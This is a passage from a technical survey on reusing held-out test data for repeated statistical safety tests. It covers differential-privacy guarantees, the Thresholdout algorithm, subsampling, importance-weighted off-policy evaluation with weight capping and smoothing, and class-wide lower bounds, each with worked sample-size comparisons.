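If one test record were replaced with a new draw from the population before the run began, the proposer would still choose each candidate with nearly the same probability, because the answers are differentially private. The chosen candidate is therefore almost as likely to win on a record in the test set as on one outside it. Its chance of winning on a record outside the test set is its true share. The same argument applies to every record, so on average the sample share differs from the true share by at most e^ε − 1 + γ. This bound covers one chosen candidate and holds only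 on average over many runs, so the sample share could still be far from the true share in an occasional run.

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) extends the guarantee to nearly every run and to all k answers at once. The proof uses a thought experiment.

1. The proposer and the mechanism complete all k rounds, which fixes the candidates and the answers.
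2. We discard the test records and draw a new test set from the distribution of data sets given those candidates and answers. This does not change how often each combination of data and answers occurs, so the answers must be accurate on the new test set as often as on the old one.
3. The mechanism gave its answers before the redraw. They can be accurate on most of the possible new test sets only if they are close to the average score over those sets.
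4. Because the answers are differentially private, knowing them changes a candidate's expected score only slightly. The average in step 3 is therefore close to the candidate's true share.

Suppose every answer is within α of its sample average, except with probability β, and the whole series is (ε, γ)-differentially private. Then, for any positive c and d, every answer is within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

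of its population average, except with probability β/c + γ/d. The tester must make β and γ much smaller than the allowed error, but this is cheap because large values of Gaussian noise are so rare.

The majority-vote attack shows that the proof fails at step 4 when scores are exact. Exact scores match the sample perfectly, so steps 1 to 3 hold. Step 4 fails because, across the data sets that could have produced the 99 scores in the running example, the vote wins on an average of about 58% of records, compared with 50% in the population.

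### How the theorem improved

Dwork and colleagues proved the first transfer theorem. With independent noise on each answer, it requires a sample of order √k (ln k)^(3/2)/τ^(5/2) to answer k queries to within τ. Bassily and colleagues reduced this to √k/τ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Much of the improvement comes from a weaker condition on γ. The earlier theorem required γ to be about (δ/k)^(1/τ), which is roughly 10⁻⁶⁶ for 100 queries when τ and δ are both 0.05. The later theorem requires only about τδ, which is 0.0025 in the same case.

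Their proof uses a hypothetical monitor that runs the whole series of tests on about 1/δ independent data sets and picks the worst answer. The monitor can use the true population because it exists only in the proof. If each run had more than a δ chance of a serious error, the monitor would probably find one. But its choice depends on the data sets only through private answers, so the choice is private too, and the average bound above rules out finding large errors so often. The result covers every answer in the series because the monitor picks the worst one.

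Other bounds cover only one candidate. Dwork and colleagues show that when an (ε, 0)-differentially private procedure chooses a single function, the sample average is off by more than ε with probability at most 6 × exp(−ε²n). To use this bound for a whole run, a tester would have to add up the errors of all k candidates. Keeping γ at zero also means adding up the ε values directly, so the required noise grows in proportion to k and the advantage over fresh data disappears.

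### Why the sample grows like √k

A noisy score can be wrong because of the noise itself, which contributes an error of order σ. It can also be wrong because the candidate fits the test records, which contributes an error of order ε, or about √k/(nσ). More noise increases one error and reduces the other. Their sum is smallest when they are about equal, which happens when σ² is about √k/n. Both errors are then of order k^(1/4)/√n. For a total error of τ, the tester needs

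n ≈ √k/τ²

records, ignoring logarithms and constants. Fresh data for every test requires about k/τ². Quadrupling the number of tests therefore doubles the records required with noise and quadruples them with fresh data.

### A noisy safety test

A tester can turn these results into a safety test as follows.

1. Before the run, fix the number of tests k, the whole-run error δ and the noise level σ.
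2. For each candidate, calculate its average score on the test records and add new Gaussian noise.
3. Subtract an allowance A for sampling error and an allowance B for the noise.
4. Approve the candidate if the result is at or above the threshold. Report the noisy score if the proposer wants it.

The tester must base the verdict on the noisy score, which reveals nothing beyond the score itself. A verdict based on the exact score would reveal information that the noise was supposed to hide.

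Rogers and colleagues provide explicit allowances that cover all k answers at once. The noise allowance is

B = σ√(2 ln(4k/δ)),

which none of the k noise values exceeds, except with probability δ/2. The sampling allowance is

A = √(m/(2nδ)),

where m is the smallest value of [k/(nσ²) − ln(1 − λ)]/λ for λ between 0 and 1. To derive A, they bound the information that k noisy answers can carry about the test data. This limits the mean squared gap between sample and population averages, even for the candidate with the largest gap. Chebyshev's inequality, which turns a mean squared error into a confidence bound, then gives A with the other half of δ.

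The published theorem gives B as half its correct value. The formula above uses the correct value, which follows from the paper's own bound on Gaussian noise. With the published value, 100 tests in the running example would appear to need about 132,000 records, fewer than the 152,100 required for separate batches, but they actually need about 244,000. With 244,000 records, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points, and the five-point margin consists of 2.7 points for sampling error and 2.3 for noise.

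The table compares the sample sizes needed for a margin of 0.05 and a whole-run error of 5%. The figures for Rogers and colleagues use the corrected formula. Those for Jung and colleagues use their version for Gaussian noise, with the noise level chosen to minimise the sample size.

| Tests | Separate batches | Verdicts only, any number of approvals | Noise, Rogers and colleagues | Noise, Jung and colleagues |
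|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 152,100 | 14,463 | 244,000 | 322,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,981,000 | 139,229 | 799,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 10,000 | 24,420,000 | 1,386,894 | 2,690,000 | 3,720,000 |

Adding noise to the results from one shared batch requires fewer records than using a separate batch for each test once there are about 215 tests, according to the corrected formula from Rogers and colleagues, or about 360, according to the one from Jung and colleagues. At 10,000 tests, adding noise requires about a ninth as many records as separate batches.

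Reporting scores rounded to whole percentage points, with every history covered, takes about 92,000 records for 100 tests. Adding noise takes fewer records than rounding only when there are more than about 740 tests, so a typical project, which might run a few hundred, would need more records with noise. Noise takes fewer records than revealing verdicts alone only above about 41,000 tests, and that threshold is higher if the run has a limit on approvals.

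A stricter error limit changes which formula needs less data. The sample size that Rogers and colleagues require grows roughly like 1/√δ because their formula uses Chebyshev's inequality. Reducing the whole-run error for 100 tests from 5% to 0.5% raises their sample size from 244,000 to about 987,000, while Jung and colleagues' rises only from 322,000 to about 406,000. At 0.5%, separate batches would need 198,100 in total.

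A better proof could reduce the number of records needed, but probably not by enough to change the comparison for small numbers of tests. Rogers and colleagues ran an attack similar to the majority vote against Gaussian noise with 5,000 records. Even with 50,000 queries, the attack's root mean square error was within a factor of 2.5 of their upper bound. Because error falls like 1/√n, a perfect bound on this error would reduce the number of records needed by at most a factor of about six. Replacing Chebyshev's inequality could reduce it further, since the inequality adds slack that the factor of 2.5 does not include.

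These figures are all for scores between 0 and 1. Importance-weighted returns can have a much wider range, and the noise must grow in proportion to the range.

### Checking the noisy answers

Rogers and colleagues also propose a method, Guess and Check, that can avoid worst-case margins of error when the proposer does little harm. It splits the test data in two. It uses one part to produce a noisy score with a guessed margin of error, which can be much narrower than the theory guarantees, and the other part to check the guess. If the scores from the two parts are close enough, the proposer sees only the noisy score and its guessed margin. Otherwise, the proposer sees a rounded score from the checking data, and the margins for later guesses must be wider.

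The guarantee covers every answer and, as with verdict-only feedback, comes from counting possible histories. A successful check can return only one message, so it adds little to the count. A failed check adds more because it returns a rounded score, which can take many values. Like Thresholdout, an algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, Guess and Check compares a proposer's own estimates with a holdout, but it also certifies a margin of error for each answer.

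In simulations with a 5% error limit, Guess and Check could answer roughly 100 times as many queries as the worst-case formula allowed, and it outperformed data splitting once there were about 2,000 records. In one run with 30,000 records, only four of 40,000 checks failed. However, the simulated proposer chose queries at random except when the query number was a perfect square, so only about 200 of the 40,000 queries depended on earlier answers. A proposer that adapted at every step would probably cause more failures and use up the error budget sooner.

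### Random subsampling as a source of noise

Adding artificial noise is not the only way to hide individual records. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, shows that a tester can get enough randomness by scoring each candidate on a different random selection of the test records. For each candidate, the tester does the following:

1. Draw a record at random from the full test set, note whether the candidate wins on it, and put the record back.
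2. Repeat this a set number of times.
3. Report the share of wins among the draws.

Differential privacy does not explain why this works so well. Suppose a query gives a score of 1 to one particular record and 0 to all others. A single draw from the test set returns 1 with probability 1/n if the record is in the set and with probability 0 if it is not. No value of ε can bound the ratio of those probabilities, so γ must be at least 1/n. Proofs based on differential privacy therefore cover only about n single-draw queries, while Blanc's proof covers about n², which is the best possible rate.

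Blanc measures stability by the average effect of removing a random record, rather than the effect of changing the worst-case record. Removing the special record changes the answer's distribution a lot, but a random removal hits that record with probability only 1/n, so the average effect is small. Blanc uses this kind of stability to derive a limit on how much information the answers carry about the test set. For win-or-lose draws, the limit is four times the total number of draws divided by n.

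For k adaptive queries, Blanc proves that the mechanism needs a sample of order √(k ln(k/δ) ln(1/δ))/τ², and that the guarantee covers every answer. The theorem does not state the constants, but putting Blanc's limit on information into the formula from Rogers and colleagues gives explicit sample sizes for the running example. A hundred tests need about 335,000 records, of which each test reads about 8,300, and 10,000 tests need about 3.8 million. Under these formulas, subsampling needs somewhat more data than Gaussian noise, but each test is faster because it reads only a small part of the data.

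Subsampling has other advantages for safety tests. Blanc's margin is narrower when a candidate's true share is close to 0 or 1, which helps when the score records a rare harm. The limit on information depends on the total number of draws, so a tester can stop early on a candidate that is clearly failing and save the remaining draws for later candidates.

The approach also works for tests that do not report an average. Suppose each of k tests runs on w randomly selected records and returns only pass or fail. Blanc shows that with a test set of order w√k records, all k verdicts have nearly the same distribution as if each test had run on w fresh records, which would take wk records in total. The tests can use any confidence bound, including Student's t-test or the bootstrap, and the tester does not have to work out how much noise to add.

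## The reusable holdout algorithm

When a tester adds noise to every score, each answer weakens the protection of all the others, even if it only confirms what the proposer already believed. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced Thresholdout, an algorithm that avoids most of this loss of protection. The proposer can use the training data freely but can use the holdout only through the algorithm. Thresholdout compares each candidate's average score on the two sets and gives out new information about the holdout only when the two averages disagree.

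### The algorithm step by step

The tester chooses a threshold T for the gap between the two averages, a noise scale σ, and a budget B of disagreements. All the noise has a Laplace distribution.

1. Before the first query, add noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. When a query arrives, stop if the budget is zero. Otherwise, compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout, and the gap between them.
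3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the noisy threshold, for this query only.
4. If the gap is no larger than the result, return the training average. The budget stays the same.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for T.

The proposer can compute the training average without help, so step 4 reveals only that the two averages are close. The introduction to Dwork and colleagues' longer paper describes the answer in step 5 as a noisy training average, but their pseudocode and proof use the holdout average.

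The table shows five candidates from the running example, with T = 0.04, σ = 0.002 and a budget of two. The first draw of noise raises T to 0.043, and the draw after query 3 changes it to 0.038.

| Query | Training average | Holdout average | Gap | Threshold for this query | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.510 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.520 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.525 | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.540 | 2 |
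| 3 | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.502 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.560 | 0.540 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.560 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.580 | 0.544 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.545 | 0 |

The third candidate overfits. The proposer tuned it until it won on 61% of the training records, but it wins on only about half of the holdout. The fifth candidate's gap is below 0.04, but it exceeds the threshold because noise lowered the threshold to 0.032. This query therefore uses up the last of the budget, and a sixth would get no answer.

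### Why agreements cost almost nothing

Steps 1 to 4 use a method from differential privacy called the sparse vector technique. It lets a tester check a long series of values against a threshold and use up the privacy budget only on the few that exceed it.

To see why, take two holdout sets that differ in one record. Changing that record moves each holdout average, and therefore each gap, by at most 1/n. Suppose the first set produces a long run of agreements followed by one disagreement. The second set produces the same sequence if the noise changes in two ways:

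1. The noise on the shared threshold is higher by 1/n. No gap has grown by more than 1/n, so every agreement is still an agreement.
2. The disagreeing query's own noise is lower by 2/n. Its gap may have shrunk by 1/n while the shared threshold rose by 1/n, so this keeps the gap above the threshold.

With noise of scales 2σ and 4σ, each change alters the probability by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)), and the two together by at most e^(1/(σn)). The noisy answer after a disagreement contributes another factor of e^(1/(σn)). A run with at most B disagreements is therefore (2B/(σn), 0)-differentially private.

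The number of agreements does not appear in this formula because the proof covers all of them with one change to the shared threshold. If each query had only its own noise, the proof would need a separate change for each agreement, and each change would add to the privacy loss.

### The guarantee and what it costs

To keep every answer within τ of the population average for up to k queries, with error probability δ, Dwork and colleagues set T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4k/δ)). The threshold can then contribute an error of 3τ/4. With high probability, the noise adds at most τ/8 and sampling error at most another τ/8. Their theorem requires a holdout of order

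(ln(k/δ)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(k/δ)/τ))}.

The first factor is the sample size that k queries would need if the proposer fixed them all in advance. The second is the increase in sample size needed to handle the disagreements. For a fixed τ, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, while the number of disagreements can grow almost as fast as n². With high probability, the budget lasts at least until the proposer has submitted B queries whose training averages are off by more than τ/2.

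Hardt (2015), a co-author, wrote in a Google blog post on the algorithm that the number of times a tester can use the holdout grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size. However, the constants in the theorem are very large. For 100 tests in the running example, with τ and δ both at 0.05, the theorem requires about 5.5 million records for each disagreement in the budget. Allowing 10,000 tests raises this only to about 8.4 million. With 100,000 tests, the square-root term gives the smaller required sample only when the budget exceeds about 32,000 disagreements.

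At this scale, a guarantee based on counting histories needs a much smaller holdout. Dwork and colleagues point out that SparseValidate, their algorithm for yes-or-no questions, can also return rounded values. Suppose the tester uses an exact threshold of 0.025 and, after a disagreement, returns the holdout average rounded to a whole percentage point. The number of possible histories is then small enough for the union bound to cover them all. The table compares the holdout sizes that keep all 100 answers within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability.

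| Disagreements allowed | Thresholdout, published theorem | Rounded answers, counting histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 million | 6,600 |
| 10 | 55 million | 61,000 |
| 100 | 552 million | 369,000 |

Separate batches would give the same accuracy with 165,900 records in total. Dwork and colleagues note that a tighter privacy analysis is possible, and newer transfer theorems would also help, but these improvements would have to cut the reusable holdout's requirement several hundredfold for it to need fewer records than separate batches.

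### The experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a common way of building a classifier. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution. A fair coin toss decided each record's label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst in the simulation proceeded as follows:

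1. Measure each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 1/√n in size, which is one standard deviation.
3. From these, select the attributes with the largest training correlations.
4. Classify each record by adding up the selected attributes, each with the sign of its correlation.

With 500 attributes, accuracy on an ordinary holdout averaged just over 63% across 100 runs, and accuracy on the training set was similar. The true accuracy was 50%, so the holdout did not reveal the overfitting.

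The majority-vote calculation explains the size of this error. By chance alone, about 5% of the 10,000 attributes (roughly 504) pass step 2, so the analyst used nearly all that passed. Their holdout correlations average about 1.53 standard deviations, so the expected holdout accuracy is about Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)), or 63%.

Dwork and colleagues then repeated the analysis, but the analyst saw holdout results only through Thresholdout, with T = 0.04. The classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate of the true accuracy. The estimate could still be off by up to about 0.04, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy when it differs from the holdout accuracy by less than that.

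The threshold provided much of the protection against overfitting to the holdout. For a useless attribute, the gap between its training and holdout correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so it rarely reaches the threshold of 0.04. Thresholdout therefore usually returned the training correlation, and the analyst could not tell which attributes happened to do well on the holdout.

In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label. A classifier that used exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. Thresholdout did not prevent the analyst from finding a good classifier.

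These experiments did not meet the theorem's requirements. Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof needs, and they used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise because it produces large values less often. With a threshold of 0.04, 10,000 queries and a 5% error probability, the theorem would require about 7.3 million holdout records for a single disagreement, but the experiment had 10,000 records. The theorem also assumes scores between 0 and 1, while normally distributed attributes can take any value. The results show that Thresholdout can work with far fewer records than the theorem requires, but they do not guarantee that it will.

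The simulated analyst was also not very adaptive. None of the 10,000 correlations depended on the result of another, so the analysis had only two rounds. A second holdout of the same size, used only for the final classifier, would have given a valid answer too. Thresholdout is more useful when an analyst makes many successive choices, a case this experiment did not test.

### Using Thresholdout for safety tests

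In a safety test, the training average usually comes from the data that the proposer used to choose the candidate. A thorough search picks candidates whose training scores are too high, so those scores tend to differ from the holdout scores. Suppose a proposer scores 100 candidates on 300 training records and submits the best one. If every candidate has a true win share of 0.50, the submitted candidate's training share will average about 0.57. For τ = 0.05, the theorem sets T at 0.0375. The expected gap of about 0.07 is larger than T, so this test will probably use up one unit of the budget.

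If nearly every candidate causes a disagreement, the budget has to be almost as large as the number of tests. Thresholdout then has little advantage over adding noise to every score.

The proposer can make agreement more likely by submitting a better estimate. Dwork and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any estimate, not only the training average, so the proposer could choose a candidate on one part of the training data and score it on another. But if the proposer keeps using the second part to choose candidates, it will overfit to that part too, and disagreements will become common again.

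A one-sided version of the algorithm also uses less budget, because a safety test needs to catch only estimates that are too high. Dwork and colleagues write the condition for a loss, where lower is better. For a share of wins or a return, the sign reverses, and a disagreement occurs when the training average exceeds the holdout average by more than the noisy threshold. If an estimate is too low, Thresholdout returns it without using any budget. The tester may then reject a safe candidate, but the low estimate can't cause an unsafe approval.

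With this version, a proposer can avoid most disagreements by subtracting an allowance for overfitting from each estimate. But a candidate passes only if its estimate is high enough, so a proposer that keeps overstating weak candidates will soon exhaust the budget. If most candidates fail, the tester could instead use the sparse vector technique to compare the holdout average directly with the pass mark. Only approvals would then use up a significant part of the budget.

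When the budget runs out, the tester must stop approving candidates until a new holdout is available. Returning exact holdout averages from then on, or resetting the budget on the same records, would undo the protection.

### From an accurate answer to an approval

With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer from Thresholdout is within τ of the true value, above or below. A safety test needs a lower bound on the true value, so the tester has to subtract τ from each answer and approve the candidate only if the result is at or above the safety threshold. In the running example, that means an answer of at least 0.55. An unsafe candidate can then pass only if some answer is too high by at least τ, so the whole-run error is at most δ.

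Comparing Thresholdout's answer directly with 0.50 would be unsafe, even if the holdout average were exactly right. Suppose a candidate has a true share of 0.47 and a holdout average of 0.47, but its training average is 0.505. The gap of 0.035 is below the threshold of 0.0375, so Thresholdout will usually return 0.505, and the tester would approve a candidate that loses more often than it wins. A proposer that knew the threshold could exploit this by raising every estimate by slightly less than T. Subtracting τ from 0.505 gives 0.455, so the candidate fails.

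### A version for medical classifiers

Developers of medical software often retrain a classifier as new cases arrive and measure it by its AUC. In *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner (2018) studied how such classifiers overfit to a fixed test set, and they adapted Thresholdout to the AUC. In their simulations, choosing the model with the best test AUC in each round led to overfitting. Their version of Thresholdout substantially reduced the overfitting but made the reported performance slightly less certain.

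The AUC can require much more noise than an average score because it compares every positive case with every negative one. In a test set of 1,000 patients with 50 positive cases, each positive case appears in 2% of the comparisons. Changing its predicted risk can therefore move the AUC by up to 0.02, whereas changing one record moves an average over the 1,000 patients by at most 0.001. Hiding that case at the same level of privacy takes 20 times as much noise.

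Feng, Gossmann, Sahiner and colleagues later wrote that existing methods with theoretical guarantees need "immensely large datasets". For smaller medical test sets, they chose to reveal only whether each update passed.

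## Importance weights and bounds for whole classes of policies

Most of the sample sizes so far assume that every record has a score between 0 and 1. But testing a new policy on logged data usually requires weighting each return by how much more likely the new policy was than the old one to take the logged actions. A weighted return can be far above 1, so a single record can affect the result much more than in the running example, and a proposer needs to fit far fewer records to pass the test.

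### How one episode can dominate the average

Suppose each episode has ten steps, with two possible actions at each step. The old policy takes each action with probability 0.5, and the candidate always takes one particular action at each step. The candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take that action, so an episode in which all ten logged actions match the candidate's has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Every other episode has a weight of zero.

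On average, one episode in 1,024 matches. A log of 1,521 episodes has about a 23% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero. If one episode matches and has a return of 1, the estimate is 1,024/1,521, or 0.67. With two such episodes, it is 1.35, which is more than any policy can achieve if the maximum return is 1. The estimate is correct on average over many logs, but in any one log it depends on a few episodes.

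Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the scores. For one test on 1,521 records, it rises from 0.031 to 32. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 628 million episodes.

Approximate bounds such as Student's t-test need far fewer records, but a proposer can exploit the weights. Suppose every episode starts in a different situation, half of all episodes succeed whatever the policy does, and the proposer knows which situations are in the log. After testing the old policy to get its score, the proposer does the following:

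1. Choose a situation and submit a candidate that always takes action A at the first step there, but otherwise acts like the old policy. If the logged episode succeeded, the score rises by 1/1,521 when the logged action was A and falls by 1/1,521 when it was not. If the episode failed, the score stays the same, and the proposer tries another situation.
2. Do the same for the second to fifth steps, which reveals the first five logged actions.
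3. After finding 15 successful episodes, submit a candidate that repeats those five actions in each of the 15 situations and otherwise acts like the old policy.

The 15 episodes now have a weight of 2⁵ = 32 each. The last candidate's true performance is still 0.50, but it scores about 0.81, and a t-test corrected for 100 candidates gives it a lower bound of about 0.54. The whole attack takes about 92 tests. In the win-or-lose example, turning 15 losses into wins would raise the score by only one percentage point.

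### Safety tests that one record can overturn

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied a related weakness by asking how many fake episodes someone would have to add to a log before a safety test approved a policy worse than the current one. The fake episodes have the highest possible return and use the actions that give the candidate policy the largest possible importance weight.

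They tested two estimators on a small grid maze and a simulation of diabetes treatment, each with 1,500 real episodes. Ordinary importance sampling, the method described so far, divides the sum of the weighted returns by the number of episodes. Weighted importance sampling divides the same sum by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased. In both problems, 49 fake episodes were enough to raise the unsafe policy's chance of passing from about 0% to about 100% with ordinary importance sampling, and one was enough with the weighted version.

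The single fake episode works because its weight can be far larger than all the others combined, which brings the weighted estimate close to that episode's return of 1. The figure of 49 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If b is the largest possible weight, k fake episodes add about bk/(1,500 + k) to the average, while the inequality subtracts b√(ln(20)/(2(1,500 + k))) at δ = 0.05. The addition exceeds the subtraction once k reaches 49, however large b is. Ozisik and Thomas caution that needing more fake episodes doesn't make ordinary importance sampling more robust. Its lower bound starts so far below the threshold that many fake episodes are needed to raise it.

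These experiments concern altered data, but they also matter for repeated tests because differential privacy requires that changing one record has little effect on the result. A test that one record can switch from almost certain failure to almost certain success does not meet this requirement for any useful ε and γ. The tester therefore has to limit how much one episode can contribute before adding noise-based protection.

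### Capping or smoothing the weights

The simplest repair is to replace every weight above a cap c with c. Ozisik and Thomas use this in their algorithm Panacea, which sets c from the number of fake episodes the user wants to withstand and the largest increase in the lower bound the user will tolerate. For ordinary importance sampling with 1,500 episodes and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a cap of about 74 if one fake episode may raise the bound by at most 0.05. For ten fake episodes, the cap is about 7.4. In the diabetes simulation, the strictest setting for weighted importance sampling raised the number of fake episodes needed from 1 to 65.

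If returns are never negative, capping the weights can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the candidate's true performance. If returns can be negative, the tester has to shift them first so that none are below zero, because capping the weight of a bad outcome would make the candidate look better.

Capping makes it hard to approve candidates that differ greatly from the old policy. With a cap of 10, the candidate that always takes the same ten actions keeps only about 1% of its estimated value. A candidate that is never more than 1.25 times as likely as the old policy to take any given action has a maximum weight of 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, so the cap doesn't affect it.

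Even a cap of 10 on the weights multiplies the required number of episodes by 100 if the margin stays at 0.05. For 100 tests, verdict-only feedback that ends at the third approval then needs about 300,000 episodes, while adding noise to every score needs about 24 million by the corrected formula from Rogers and colleagues.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, shrink large weighted returns gradually instead. They replace each weighted return x with ln(1 + λx)/λ, where λ is a small positive number fixed in advance. With λ = 1/39, a value of 1 becomes 0.99, while a value of 1,024 becomes 129. For returns that are never negative, a short proof gives a lower bound on the true performance V:

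1. The records are independent, so the expected value of the product of all n terms (1 + λx) is (1 + λV)ⁿ.
2. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds (1 + λV)ⁿ/δ with probability at most δ.
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λn shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, V is at least the smoothed average minus ln(1/δ)/(λn).

The bound does not depend on the largest possible weight. Smoothing lowers the estimate by at most λ times the average squared weighted return. In the ten-step example, that average is 512 if half the episodes succeed, while the squared range is about a million. With λ chosen to balance the two losses, about 2.5 million episodes are enough to keep the average lower bound within 0.05 of the truth, compared with 628 million for Hoeffding's inequality. The bound also works with verdict-only feedback. Covering all 166,750 possible tests in a run that stops at the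 third approval raises the requirement to about 12 million episodes.

Sakhi and colleagues developed the method for single-step decisions, such as which advertisement to show. In 110 trials, they used it to choose among four policies, including the one that had collected the data. With this method they never chose a policy worse than that one, but they sometimes did when they picked the policy with the highest ordinary estimate.

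### Noise scaled to the variance

Standard differential privacy sets the amount of noise by the range of the scores, even if nearly all of them are close together. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, scale it to each query's standard deviation in the sample instead. For scores between 0 and 1, their algorithm adds Gaussian noise whose variance is the larger of two numbers:

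- the sample variance divided by n√(2 ln(2k)/k)
- k/n²

The second number sets a minimum, which matters for importance weights because if no logged episode matches the candidate, every weighted return is zero and so is the sample variance. Without the minimum, the tester would then report an exact zero and reveal that there was no match.

Using the sample variance makes the noise level depend on the data, so the usual privacy proof doesn't give a useful guarantee. Feldman and Steinke instead use the average effect of removing one record, as Blanc later did for subsampling. Apart from constants and a lower-order term, each answer is about as accurate as an average over n/√k fresh records. For 100 queries on 1,521 records, that is about 150 fresh records per query, compared with 15 if the data were split among the queries.

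The improvement is greatest when the variance is small compared with the squared range, as it often is for the difference between two similar policies. But weighted returns must first be divided by their maximum, so the lower-order term still depends on the largest weight. The theorem also limits only the expected size of the worst error. Turning this into a 95% guarantee with Markov's inequality makes the allowed error 20 times larger. 100 tests of candidates like the one in the ten-step example then require about 43 billion episodes, compared with 256 billion when noise is scaled to the range. An earlier, more complicated algorithm by Feldman and Steinke gives a high-probability guarantee directly.

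### Private policy evaluation

Researchers have built differentially private methods for evaluating policies, but to protect the people whose records are in the log. *Differentially Private Policy Evaluation* (Balle, Gomrokchi and Precup, 2016) presented the first such methods. They work on-policy, meaning the data come from the policy under evaluation. They estimate the expected return from each state, fit a linear formula to the estimates, and add Gaussian noise to the formula's coefficients.

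If only one patient ever reached a certain state, changing that patient's record could completely change the estimate for that state. Adding enough noise to hide this worst case would make the results useless. Balle and colleagues therefore use smooth sensitivity, which sets the noise according to how much the estimate could change for data sets similar to the actual one. It also ensures that the noise level itself reveals little. On simulated problems with large data sets, their methods were about as accurate as ordinary evaluation.

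*Privacy Preserving Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, Thomas and Miklau, 2019) extended this work to data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Its algorithm fits the estimate in many small steps. At each step it draws one episode at random, calculates a correction using the importance ratios, limits the correction's size, and adds Gaussian noise before applying it. In the on-policy case, where a direct comparison is possible, the algorithm gave stronger privacy than the methods of Balle and colleagues for the same prediction error.

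Both papers protect a person's whole record rather than each step separately. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) likewise treats one patient's full course of treatment as one data point. Repeated safety tests need to protect whole episodes, because episodes are the independent records. Protecting each step with ε = 0.1 would give a ten-step episode a combined ε of up to 1, so one episode could make some outcomes 2.7 times as likely.

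Qiao and Wang learn a new policy instead of evaluating a given one. In problems with few states, they add noise once to the counts of how often each state, action and next state occurred. A tester could then evaluate any number of policies from the noisy counts without using more of the privacy budget. To use these private estimates as safety tests, the tester would also have to show that they stay close to the true performance when the proposer chooses candidates adaptively, and turn them into lower bounds with a known error rate.

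### When the records are not independent

Records may be dependent because several episodes come from the same patient, or because a policy changed during data collection in response to earlier episodes. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer, 2022) measures this dependence with a number ψ between 0 and 1. ψ is the worst-case change in one record's distribution when all the other records are known, averaged over the records. It is 0 when the records are independent.

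Differential privacy provably still protects against overfitting, but with an extra error of up to 2ψ. With ψ = 0.02, this uses up 0.04 of a 0.05 margin, and keeping the rest of the error within the remaining 0.01 would require about 25 times as many records. With ψ at 0.025 or more, no margin remains, and more records help only if they also reduce ψ. The result cannot improve by more than a constant factor, because in some cases a private procedure has an error of order ψ. When one person contributes several similar episodes, it is best to combine them into one record, as in the Adobe work.

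Another approach allows any dependence between records, provided that each query's sample average would be reliable if the query had been chosen in advance. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) shows that under this condition, a tester who adds noise from a fixed distribution can answer only about n adaptive queries, compared with about n² when records are independent. In the paper's example, the sample contains a few distinct records, each repeated many times, and an attacker gradually identifies them.

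Counting histories handles dependence more easily, because the tester only needs a bound for one fixed candidate that allows for the dependence.

### Bounds that hold for every policy in a class

A tester can make adaptive choice harmless by making the lower bounds hold at once for every policy the proposer could submit. The proposer may then see exact scores, or even the test records, and run any number of tests, because the bounds already cover whichever candidate it submits. The tester must fix the class of permitted policies before looking at the data and reject any candidate outside it.

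A bound that covers a whole class of N policies needs as many records as a bound for a fixed list of N candidates. It therefore needs fewer records than counting histories whenever the class contains fewer policies than there are possible tests.

| Feedback in a run of 100 tests | Possible tests |
|---|---|
| Verdicts, stopping at the third approval | 166,750 |
| Verdicts, no limit on approvals | about 2¹⁰⁰ |
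| Scores rounded to whole percentage points | about 2⁶⁵⁹ |
| Exact scores | about 2¹⁷⁷³ |

The marketing team that chooses between two offers in each of 99 segments has 2⁹⁹ possible policies. With 14,324 records, every policy has a valid lower bound, so the team can study the results of each segment and change its offers as often as it likes. If the team received only verdicts for 100 tests, it would need slightly more records and learn far less. But if it expects no more than three approvals, it would need almost 80% fewer records by accepting verdicts alone.

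Each additional yes-or-no choice in a policy doubles the class and requires another 139 records. Policies that differ only in a short written instruction can also form a manageable class. If the instruction is 20 words long and its words come from a list of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ candidates, and 37,441 records are enough. But in the majority-vote attack, a policy can make a separate choice in every situation, and each new record adds a new situation. The class therefore grows faster than the data, so a class-wide bound can never cover it.

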